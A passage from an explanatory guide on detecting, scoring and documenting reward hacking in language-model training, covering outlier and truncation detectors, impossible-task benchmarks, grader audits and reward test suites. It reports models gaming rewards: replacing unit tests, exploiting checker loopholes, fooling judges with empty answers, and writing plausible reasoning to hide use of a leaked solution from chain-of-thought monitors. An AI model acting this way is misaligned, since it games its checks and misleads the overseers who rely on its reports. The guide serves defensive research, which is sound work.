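This distance accounts for how much the earlier responses vary in each direction. Suppose z has two independent components with averages of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. A response at (3, 0) has D² = 9. A response at (2, 1.5) is closer to the average by ordinary distance, but it has D² = 4 + 9 = 13 because the second component is rarely that far from its average.

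If the earlier responses follow a multivariate normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives the probability of a distance at least as large as the one observed. The probabilities here are 1.1% and 0.15%, so with a threshold of 1% the program flags only the second response. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of responses it flags, and a rising MOP suggests that exploits are spreading. Miao and colleagues propose using MOP to choose training settings and decide when to stop a run.

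Across four language models and 15 datasets, they report that exploitative responses consistently appeared as outliers, while normal ones stayed close to the earlier distribution. They used GPT-4 to identify the exploitative responses, so the test does not show whether the method catches exploits that GPT-4 misses.

Even if training changed nothing, a 1% threshold would flag about 1% of responses, and more if the earlier responses had heavier tails than a normal distribution. A good answer in a style the earlier model never used could also be flagged. An exploit that the earlier model already wrote often, such as mild padding, may not be flagged.

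Miao and colleagues also use the distance as a training penalty, which they call IBL. A developer who uses this penalty needs another way to detect exploits, because the policy can lower the MOP by keeping its exploits within the range of the earlier responses.

### Cutting the reasoning short

Some exploits are visible in the policy's chain of thought, and a second language model can flag them. Others come with reasoning that looks sound. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) calls these exploits implicit and proposes a test for them called TRACE. The test is based on the idea that an exploit usually takes less work than the real task. For example, a policy that copies a leaked answer can give it almost immediately, even if it writes a long explanation.

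TRACE needs the prompt, the chain of thought, the training reward and the ability to continue generating from a partial response. It works as follows:

1. Cut the reasoning at several points, each a percentage of its full length.
2. At each cut, add the tags that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the policy has to answer at once.
3. Score the forced answers with the training reward. For mathematics, the researchers averaged five answers per cut, and for code they took one answer and used the share of tests it passed.
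4. Plot the average reward against the percentage of reasoning kept, and calculate the area under the curve.

Suppose the cuts are at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. An honest solution might earn 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, for an area of 0.28. A response that relies on a leaked answer might earn 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1 and 1, for an area of 0.90. The program flags any response that scores above the threshold, which is the average score of the policy before reinforcement learning.

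The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. In one version of the mathematics task, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number, and in another the checker accepted any negative number. In the programming task, the prompt contained a solution, or the checker accepted any program containing the word "else". They counted a response as an exploit if the policy failed when given a wrong hint, or if the response failed when scored with the loophole closed. This check is more direct than TRACE, but developers can use it only for known loopholes.

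Some policies that exploited the negative-number loophole reasoned correctly to 115,200 and then answered −115,200. A monitor that read the reasoning found little wrong with it. TRACE detected the exploit because the policies also gave negative answers when forced to answer early.

The researchers compared TRACE with language-model monitors of 72 billion parameters for mathematics and 32 billion for code. They report gains in F1, which combines precision and recall, of over 65% and over 30% respectively. In a separate test of a 3-billion-parameter policy on data with and without a leaked answer, the results were:

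| Task | TRACE, F1 | Monitor reading the reasoning, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | nearly 1.0 | about 0.7 |
| Programming | about 0.6 | below 0.1 |

If precision and recall were equal, an F1 of 0.6 would mean that four in ten flags were wrong and that the method missed four in ten exploits. The programming monitor scored low even though the prompt included instructions not to use the solution and to admit any use of it. Instead of admitting that it had used the solution, the policy wrote a plausible derivation of the code.

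Training logs would not have helped much in detecting the exploit in the mathematics runs with leaked answers. Response length and KL divergence changed in similar ways whether or not the policy was exploiting the loophole, while the TRACE score rose sharply only when the policy exploited it.

TRACE cannot run when there is no reasoning to cut. In the programming task with the faulty checker, the smallest policy (1.5 billion parameters) stopped writing a chain of thought, so the researchers left it out of the comparison. Checking for a sharp fall in reasoning length would have revealed that change with less computation.

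The threshold can also cause false alarms. A model that solves a problem early and then checks it three times has a high TRACE score, even though it is only overthinking. Training can also make a policy faster at solving problems legitimately, which raises its score above that of the starting model. The threshold may also miss an exploit that takes many steps to find, such as working out how to edit a test file, because the exploit may look like legitimate work.

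A developer can reduce these errors by using the scores to sort responses before reading them. The researchers clustered responses by TRACE score, analysed the text in each cluster and identified the loopholes they had planted. The same method could help identify an unknown loophole if it occurs in enough prompts to leave a pattern.

### Tasks built to tempt a model

The methods described so far look for exploits during a training run. Researchers can also test a finished model on tasks where they know what an exploit would look like. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) changes the unit tests of existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written description. A program can then pass only by violating the description, for example by recognising the test inputs or editing the tests.

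The pass rate is therefore the cheating rate. GPT-5 passed 76% of the time on tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, when one expected value in the tests was changed slightly. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so this 2025 figure is not an estimate for current models.

When a task is impossible because its tests contradict its description, a pass is rarely a false alarm, but the pass rate doesn't count failed attempts to cheat. The instructions also have to state clearly that the description takes priority over the tests, because otherwise a model might reasonably treat the tests as a correction to the description.

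*EvilGenie* (2025) uses programming problems that a model can solve honestly, in an environment where it can easily hard-code answers or edit the test files. This is closer to ordinary work, but passing the tests no longer proves that the model cheated. The researchers therefore combined held-out tests, a language-model judge and a check for edited test files, and compared the results with human review. The judge worked well on clear cases, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. The researchers observed explicit cheating by OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.

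Held-out tests can miss cheating. A program that edits the visible tests but also solves the problem, as some did in the LeetCode experiment, passes the hidden tests too. Held-out tests can also wrongly flag a legitimate program as cheating because it fails on an unusual input.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

Evaluators who find exploits still have to decide how to score them. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It calls this the model's time horizon. In June 2026 METR put one model's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating, and called none of the figures robust.

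An invented example shows why the result can move so far. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours. It succeeds honestly in four, fails in three and cheats in three. Suppose also that its odds of success fall smoothly with task length according to

log-odds of success = 0.6 · log₂(h/t)

where t is the length of the task and h the time horizon. Solving for h gives:

| Treatment of the three cheating attempts | Success rate | Time horizon |
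|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave them out | 57% | 22 hours |
| Count them as successes | 70% | 43 hours |

Three attempts change the horizon fourfold. Success falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest change in the success rate moves the halfway point a long way. The change also pushes the estimate beyond the 16-hour tasks in the test, where the result depends on the assumed curve.

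Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model does the task as asked, which is what most users care about, while counting it as success measures how often the model can satisfy the grader by any means. Excluding cheating attempts makes a model that cheats mainly on problems it cannot solve look more capable than it is. If evaluators report the number of cheating attempts beside each result, readers can decide how to count them.

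### Rare exploits and false alarms

A detector that works well in an experiment can be nearly useless early in training, when exploits are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of honest responses. The table applies it to 10,000 responses, first with equal numbers of both kinds, then with the 0.09% cheating rate of the LeetCode model before training:

| Responses that contain an exploit | Exploits caught | Honest responses flagged | Share of flags that are right |
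|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 9 | 8 | 500 | 1.6% |

In the second case, a developer who penalised every flagged response would mostly penalise honest work. F1 also depends on how common exploits are, and here it falls from 0.92 to 0.03 with the same detector. Scores from a test with many exploits, including those for TRACE, therefore do not apply to a run with few exploits.

The share of responses the detector flags can still be informative. If the detector's error rates stay the same and this share rises from 5% to 9%, exploits have grown to nearly 5% of responses. A developer could act on that rise without trusting any single flag. But error rates can change as the policy's writing changes, so someone has to check a sample of the flagged responses.

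### Reading the responses

Hugging Face recommends reading generated text because some faults, such as a setting that cuts responses off too soon, are hard to see in the metrics but obvious in the text. The CoRe team, for example, found out why its rewrites were getting longer only when it read some. Hugging Face's PPO software prints prompts, responses and scores side by side at intervals during training.

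Random reading works best for common exploits. The chance of seeing an exploit at least once in n responses is

1 − (1 − q)^n

where q is the share of responses that contain it. With ten responses, the chance is 65% if q is 10%, but less than 10% if q is 1%. A 95% chance of seeing the rarer exploit takes 299 responses, and an exploit as rare as the LeetCode model's initial cheating would take more than 3,300.

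Developers can improve those odds by reading the responses with the highest reward, the longest and shortest ones, those that reached the length limit, and those on which the grader and a held-out test disagree. They also need to read some random responses, because an exploit that no automatic measure detects will not be more common in these groups than elsewhere.

Readers also need to see everything the grader saw, including the reference answer and the test results. Someone who read only the reasoning that led to 115,200 might spot the miscount but would miss the exploit, which was the minus sign in the final answer.

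## Documentation and tests for known exploits

Developers who find an exploit can document it so that other teams don't have to rediscover it, but even clear documentation can go unused. Rennie and colleagues explained in their original paper why captions ended in "with a" and how to stop it. Several years later, in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023) classified 25 captioning systems published between 2018 and 2022 by how their training code treated the end token. Twelve included it in the reward, eight left it out, and the researchers could not find the code for the other five.

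### How an exploit with a known repair spread

All eight systems without the end token date from 2020 or later and make up nearly half of the sample's 17 systems from that period. Hu and colleagues list the same code repository for two of the eight, so some developers may have inherited the setting with the code.

The setting also raised developers' scores, which gave them a reason to keep it. Hu and colleagues trained a small captioning model from four random seeds, each time with and without the end token. Leaving the token out raised the average CIDEr-D score on the test images from 128.9 to 130.9, although about half of the captions then ended in a fragment.

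The effect was large enough to distort comparisons between published systems. Retraining AoANet, a 2019 system, without the end token raised its score from 127.6 to 131.0. X-Transformer, a 2020 system, scored 131.8 with the token. The exploit could therefore make up most of the difference between two generations of systems.

A reader could easily miss the exploit in a published paper, because researchers usually print only a few captions and about half of an affected model's captions are complete. The description of the method may not reveal it either. In *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, Luo (2020) proposed comparing each sampled caption's score with the average score of the other captions sampled for the same image, which raised one model's CIDEr score from 126.6 to 129.6. The paper never mentions the end token, so a reader could not tell from it whether fragments had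 contributed to the scores. Hu and colleagues had to inspect the code to establish that the reward counted the end token.

### What a record needs to contain

A useful record starts with the exact reward code, because descriptions in words or formulas are often incomplete or wrong. The cosine reward formula in Yeo and colleagues' appendix has its endpoints swapped, so a developer who implemented it would reward long correct answers and short wrong ones, the reverse of what the researchers intended. Names are no more reliable, since three programs that all compute a "repetition penalty" can give the same duplicated sentence a score of 0.4, 0.5 or 1.

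The captioning exploit shows how much can depend on one line. The end token enters the calculation twice, once when the program counts how common each run of words is and again when it scores a caption. Hu and colleagues tried all four combinations:

| | Token included in the word counts | Token left out of the word counts |
|---|---|---|
| Token included in the score | Normal score, no fragments | Lower score, fragments |
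| Token left out of the score | Lower score, fragments | Higher score, fragments |

A developer who makes the repair in only one place therefore still gets the fragments and also loses the higher score. If the record contained only the advice to "include the end token", developers could still make this mistake.

The record should also include the conditions under which the exploit appeared, such as the starting model, the data and the length of training. Sample outputs let readers check the diagnosis. In the experiment with 20-character summaries, for example, the 256-token outputs showed that the model had failed to learn rather than found a loophole. The record should also describe the signal that revealed the exploit, so that the next team knows what to monitor, and the drawbacks of the repair, so that they can decide whether to adopt it.

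For the captioning fragments, a completed record could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | A complete and accurate description of a photograph |
| Reward code | CIDEr-D on runs of one to four words, with the end token left out of both the word counts and the score |
| Conditions | MSCOCO images; imitation training for 8 epochs, then reinforcement learning for 20; four seeds; also seen in AoANet, X-Transformer and ExpansionNet |
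| Sample outputs | "a beach with a surfboard on"; "a street with a bus on" |
| Why it pays | Common word runs match the human captions, and the extra words bring a short caption closer to the expected length |
| Signal | The share of captions ending in words such as "a", "with" or "the" rises to about 50%; nearly 90% of the fragments end in "a" |
| Misleading signal | CIDEr-D rises |
| Repair | Treat the end token as a word in both places, and score each caption up to its first end token |
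| Cost | About 2 points of CIDEr-D |
| Test | "A man on a horse" must score higher than "a man on a horse with a" |
| Remaining exploit | An invented ending, such as "with a bag", can still score higher than stopping |

Hu and colleagues also deleted the fragments from the finished captions and scored the captions again. The average fell to about 1.5 points below that of the models trained with the end token. (The paper's summary row gives 1.1, which does not match its four seeds.) They conclude that leaving out the token makes it harder for the model to learn meaningful content. The length check in CIDEr-D could also explain the drop, because a caption at the expected length that loses two words keeps only 94.6% of its score. If that happened to half of the captions, the average would fall by about 3.5 points, more than the whole drop. The comparison shows that the higher score came from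 the fragments, but not that the rest of the caption was worse.

### A signature for the end token

To make the setting visible, Hu and colleagues wrote *SacreEOS*, a software library that produces a short signature for researchers to print beside their results. A typical one is

STANDARD_wInit+Cider-D[n4,s6.0]+average[nspi5]+1.0.0

The first word means that the reward counts the end token. The next part describes how the program sets up its word counts. The signature then gives the metric, with runs of up to four words and a length setting of 6. After that comes the baseline, which here averages over five sampled captions per image. The last part is the library version. A reader can therefore see both the end-token setting and the kind of baseline that Luo changed.

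Researchers with existing code can create a signature by answering a few questions, without changing the code. This makes the method easy to adopt, but the signature is only as accurate as their answers. If the library calculates the reward itself, it generates the signature automatically and checks that sampled captions end properly. The library has no default setting for the end token. Hu and colleagues chose not to say which version was correct because so many published systems used each one.

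*SacreEOS* also includes a demonstration that trains two versions of a small captioning model, one with the end token and one without, for 50 epochs each. In the example output, the version with the token produces no fragments and the other produces 531. Running the faulty version checks that the detector works. If a developer ran only the repaired version and found no fragments, the detector might just be unable to recognise them.

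The signature covers one family of training methods and a few metrics. A similar line for a language model could list the sampling settings, the KL estimator, the treatment of cut-off responses and the weight of each penalty. Hu and colleagues invite other researchers to publish signatures, but do not report how many have.

### Warnings in software documentation

Developers read Hugging Face's training FAQ at a more useful time, while they are choosing settings. It warns about negative KL estimates and lists the sampling settings that avoid them. It suggests that developers who have trouble with other settings return to these and check whether the trouble persists, which helps distinguish a sampling fault from a fault in the reward.

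The FAQ is an incomplete record of the exploit, however, because it contains no sample output, no training run in which the exploit occurred and no estimate of the safe settings' drawbacks. A worked example with probabilities would have exposed the reversed minimum-length case, and might have helped the developer who asks in *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation* for an explanation of the warning.

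Such warnings also go out of date. The contents page for Hugging Face's *TRL* still lists a training FAQ, but now marks the PPO software as experimental. The practical tips in the PPO documentation don't mention negative divergence. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, TRL has also deleted the controller that adjusted the KL penalty's weight during training. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* says that strong assumptions in this field "have a short half-life".

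A developer who trains with GRPO and no KL penalty can ignore the warning, but it becomes relevant again if they turn on the penalty and restrict sampling. They would then need a signal other than a negative KL estimate, because GRPO's usual estimate cannot be negative. A record should therefore state the software version and settings it applies to, and someone should rerun its test after each major update.

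### Reward Reports and lists of examples

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes a broader document for reinforcement-learning systems, called a Reward Report. It builds on model cards, which describe a trained model, and datasheets, which describe a dataset. The report would describe what a system optimises and how developers intend it to perform, so that affected people and regulators can discuss these choices before the system is in use.

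*SacreEOS* lacks the statement of intent. The summarisers that copied whole sentences had exploited their reward only if the developers wanted new wording, and the developers could have recorded their intent in a Reward Report beforehand. But a report written before training cannot list exploits found later, so developers would have to add them, with the code and tests that another team needs to reproduce them.

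DeepMind's public list of specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, collects examples from many kinds of AI system. It is most useful for suggesting what might go wrong. For example, the boat in the CoastRunners racing game earned points by hitting the same targets repeatedly. A language-model policy can similarly earn reward by repeating a step that a process reward model scores highly. A developer can test for this by appending a copy of a correct step and checking that the total reward does not rise.

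### A test suite for a reward function

Developers can write many known exploits as tests, each with a pair of responses and a rule about which should score higher. The tests don't require training a model, so developers can run them whenever the reward code changes. The last column of the table gives a reward that fails each test, based on scores calculated or reported earlier.

| Test | Expected ordering | Exploit it guards against | A reward that fails |
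|---|---|---|---|
| Empty response | The first three steps of a solution score higher than no text | Giving up | Partial credit with a floor at zero: both score 0 if neither has a box |
| One token or a short opening | A correct answer scores higher than a colon or "Thought process:" | Fooling a judge | Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as judge: accepted about 90% of one policy's empty openings |
| Repeated sentence | A wrong answer scores at least as high as the same answer padded with repeats | Padding for a length reward | Cosine reward: −8.54 at 3,584 tokens, −1.46 at 10,752 |
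| Reworded repetition | One sentence scores higher than the sentence followed by a rewording | Evading an n-gram penalty | Three-word repetition penalty: no deduction for either |
| Cut-off sentence | A complete caption scores higher than the same caption with "with a" added | Collecting credit for fragments | CIDEr-D without the end token: 0.63 against 0.86 |
| Tags without content | A correct answer without tags scores higher than a wrong answer after an empty reasoning block | Satisfying only the format rule | Equal format and accuracy rewards: both score the same |
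| Text beyond the cap | A response that ends at the cap scores higher than one that continues | Hiding extra text from the grader | CoRe's original reward: the same score for both |
| Correct short answer | A correct answer of 500 tokens scores higher than a wrong one of 4,000 | Padding to a target length | L1's exact-length reward with a target of 4,000: −0.05 against 0 |

A test that expects one output to score strictly higher than another fails if they tie. If a finished rewrite and one that runs on get the same score, the reward does nothing to discourage running on, and a small bonus elsewhere can make the one that runs on score higher.

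Developers accept some failures deliberately. Those who use an exact-length reward might accept the last result in the table, because a user who asks for 4,000 tokens of reasoning may want the model to use them. The test still makes the trade-off explicit before training starts. Similarly, an empty reasoning block before a correct answer may be acceptable for simple arithmetic, but not when the user needs to check the working.

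Developers should run the suite on the final number the training algorithm receives, as well as on each component. Hugging Face recommends checking a reward model on extreme cases, for example whether clearly positive and clearly negative texts get different scores when the goal is positive sentiment. If Ziegler and colleagues had run such a check through their complete training code, they would have found the reversed sign before leaving the run overnight. The reward model alone would have passed the check, because the error was elsewhere in the code.

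Hugging Face also points out that the prompt can dominate a reward model's score, although the policy cannot change the prompt. A developer can check for this by scoring one response with many prompts. To correct it, Hugging Face suggests subtracting the score of the prompt alone from the score of the prompt and response together. This matters mainly for algorithms other than GRPO, because GRPO already removes per-prompt constants.

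The KL penalty needs its own test, preferably one that uses two small distributions with a known divergence. Comparing a model with an exact copy of itself would not reveal a faulty sampler, because every log ratio would be zero whichever tokens were sampled. In the minimum-length example, the true divergence was 2.22 nats per token, but the restricted sampler gave −4.50. A correct sampler should give a value close to 2.22 when averaged over enough tokens.

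### Changes that should leave the score alone

Other tests change a response without changing its meaning and check that the score stays roughly the same. For a mathematics checker, a developer might write the answer as 1/2, 0.5 and "one half". For a program, they might rename the variables. If a judge compares two responses, the developer can swap their order.

Formatting deserves particular attention because a policy can easily change it. For example, the developer can put asterisks around each word of a repetitive response and check that the repetition score doesn't change.

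Learned graders rarely give differently worded responses exactly the same score, so the developer has to choose a tolerance. Under GRPO, the spread of scores among responses to the same prompt is a sensible guide. If that spread has a standard deviation of 0.2 and adding a heading raises the score by 0.1, the heading raises the response's advantage by about half a standard deviation. That is a substantial incentive, even if 0.1 looks small on the grader's scale.

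The suite also needs tests in which a small change alters the meaning. Replacing 115,200 with −115,200 should turn a correct answer into a wrong one, but a checker with the negative-number loophole would accept both. In prose, the developer can remove "not" from an important sentence or replace a correct name with a plausible wrong one. These tests would catch a grader that gave every response the same score, which would pass every test of stability.

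### Why a correct ranking is not enough

A reward can rank every pair of individual responses correctly and still make the policy worse during training. In the three-response example, the reward put no pair in the wrong order, yet the policy produced fewer solutions after 20 updates than at the start.

Tests on batches of responses can catch some of these cases. The per-token length penalty that favoured short answers to a school problem passes the pairwise tests, because a short correct answer scores higher than a long correct answer, and both score higher than a wrong one. But it fails a batch test in which the developer scores 100 long answers, 90 of them correct, and 100 short answers, 75 of them correct, because the less accurate batch has the higher average reward.

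To use this method, the developer has to decide how much accuracy they would give up for a given reduction in answer length. They also need realistic estimates of how accuracy changes with length, which they can get by asking the starting model to answer at several lengths.

### Short training runs on each component

Hugging Face advises developers to start with one reward signal, check that the policy can optimise it and then add others. Developers can also use this procedure to find exploits, by training a separate policy against each component of the reward and reading the responses. A run on the repetition penalty alone shows whether the policy shortens its responses, varies its filler or writes something the developer had not considered. The responses will usually be poor, since the reward omits most of the goal, but the purpose is to find the easiest way to satisfy each component.

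The developer should then train briefly on pairs of components, because some exploits need two. A limit on how much text the grader receives is harmless until another part of the reward favours longer text. In CoRe, this combination rewarded the policy for hedging, and nothing in the reward discouraged it.

It is hard to choose how long a trial should run. In the LeetCode environment, policies learned to replace the tests within about 80 to 100 steps, so a 50-step trial could have ended before the cheating was obvious. A 100-step trial on that task takes 25,600 responses. RecGPT-Mobile's fixed penalty on length looked successful early on and only later removed nearly all the reasoning. A trial that ends while the reward is still climbing steeply is weak evidence that a longer run would be free of exploits.

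Developers can save computing time by using a smaller model, but Hugging Face warns that small models may be unable to learn a complicated task. They may also miss a complicated exploit that a larger model might find. If a small model does reword its filler, the reward has a problem.

### Auditing a grader before training

Zhao and colleagues tested judges by giving them empty responses. This is a good model for an audit because it required no reinforcement learning and gave an error rate for each judge. They then measured their fix the same way, and one judge's false acceptance rate fell from 12.6% to 0.1%.

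The worst result in an audit matters more than the average, because a policy can specialise in whichever response works best. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, used as the judge, accepted one empty response 53.6% of the time, far above its overall rate, which would have suggested that it was safe to use. A policy that could solve only 40% of the questions would get more reward by always giving the empty response.

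A judge that passes every test may still accept the exploit occasionally. If it rejects a lone colon as the answer to all of 300 randomly chosen questions, its true acceptance rate for that response could still be as high as about 1%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 questions, all with the response rejected. These figures apply only to that response and to questions like the ones tested.

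To look for unknown exploits, a developer can give a capable language model the reward code and ask it for the highest-scoring response that does not do the task. People can try this too, as researchers did with AlpacaEval's "null model". These searches may find attacks that a policy would almost never write by chance. The developer can rank the results by estimating how often the starting model produces each exploit and how much reward it gains. An exploit that appears once in 1,000 responses usually needs attention before one that requires a carefully written paragraph of instructions to the judge.

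Searching the environment for loopholes matters as much as searching the grader. In the LeetCode case, reviewing which functions and files the submitted code could change would have revealed the loophole without any sampling. The developer can fix it by running the tests where the submitted code cannot alter them, then permanently keep a program that tries to replace the tests to check that the fix still works.

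### When repairs create new problems

Each repair changes which response earns reward most easily, so a developer has to rerun the complete test suite, not only the test that failed. For example, when Nie and colleagues rewarded supported sentences, their policy wrote supported sentences that added nothing.

Once the repaired captioning reward passes the cut-off test, the developer can extend the suite with a test that requires "a man on a horse" to score higher than "a man on a horse with a bag" when the photograph shows a hat instead of a bag. The reward fails this test even with the end token included, so the developer would need a reward that checks whether the objects in a caption are in the image.

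Repeated repairs can also overfit the test suite. If a developer trains a judge to reject a fixed list of phrases and then tests it on the same list, a perfect score is weak evidence that the judge will reject other phrases. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping their ten test responses out of the judge's training data. Other developers can set aside some examples of each exploit and never use them to design a repair.

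### Whether written accounts teach models to cheat

Language models learn from public text, so a detailed account of an exploit could end up in the training data of a later model. Anthropic researchers studied this risk in 2025 by training models on synthetic documents that discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it. Reward hacking became more likely after training on documents that described Claude, the company's model, as often exploiting its rewards, and less likely after training on documents that described it as never doing so. Further training like that used for released models removed the most severe behaviour.

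Those documents made claims about how an AI model typically behaves, and the experiment does not show that a technical record of a faulty reward and its repair would have the same effect. Still, the result gives authors a reason to describe the exploit as a fault that developers corrected, and to avoid suggesting that all capable models cheat.

Keeping exploits secret would offer limited protection. The LeetCode policies learned to replace the tests although nothing in the prompt indicated that they could, and captioning models learned to add fragments without being trained on descriptions of the exploit. Secrecy would also leave developers to repeat each other's mistakes, as many captioning researchers did even though a fix had been published.

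It makes more sense to keep test inputs secret than descriptions of exploits. A developer can publish the reward code, the cause, the fix and a few examples, and keep the other examples private. Other teams can then write their own tests from the description, and the developer can still use the private examples to check whether a model or a judge has learned more than the published ones.
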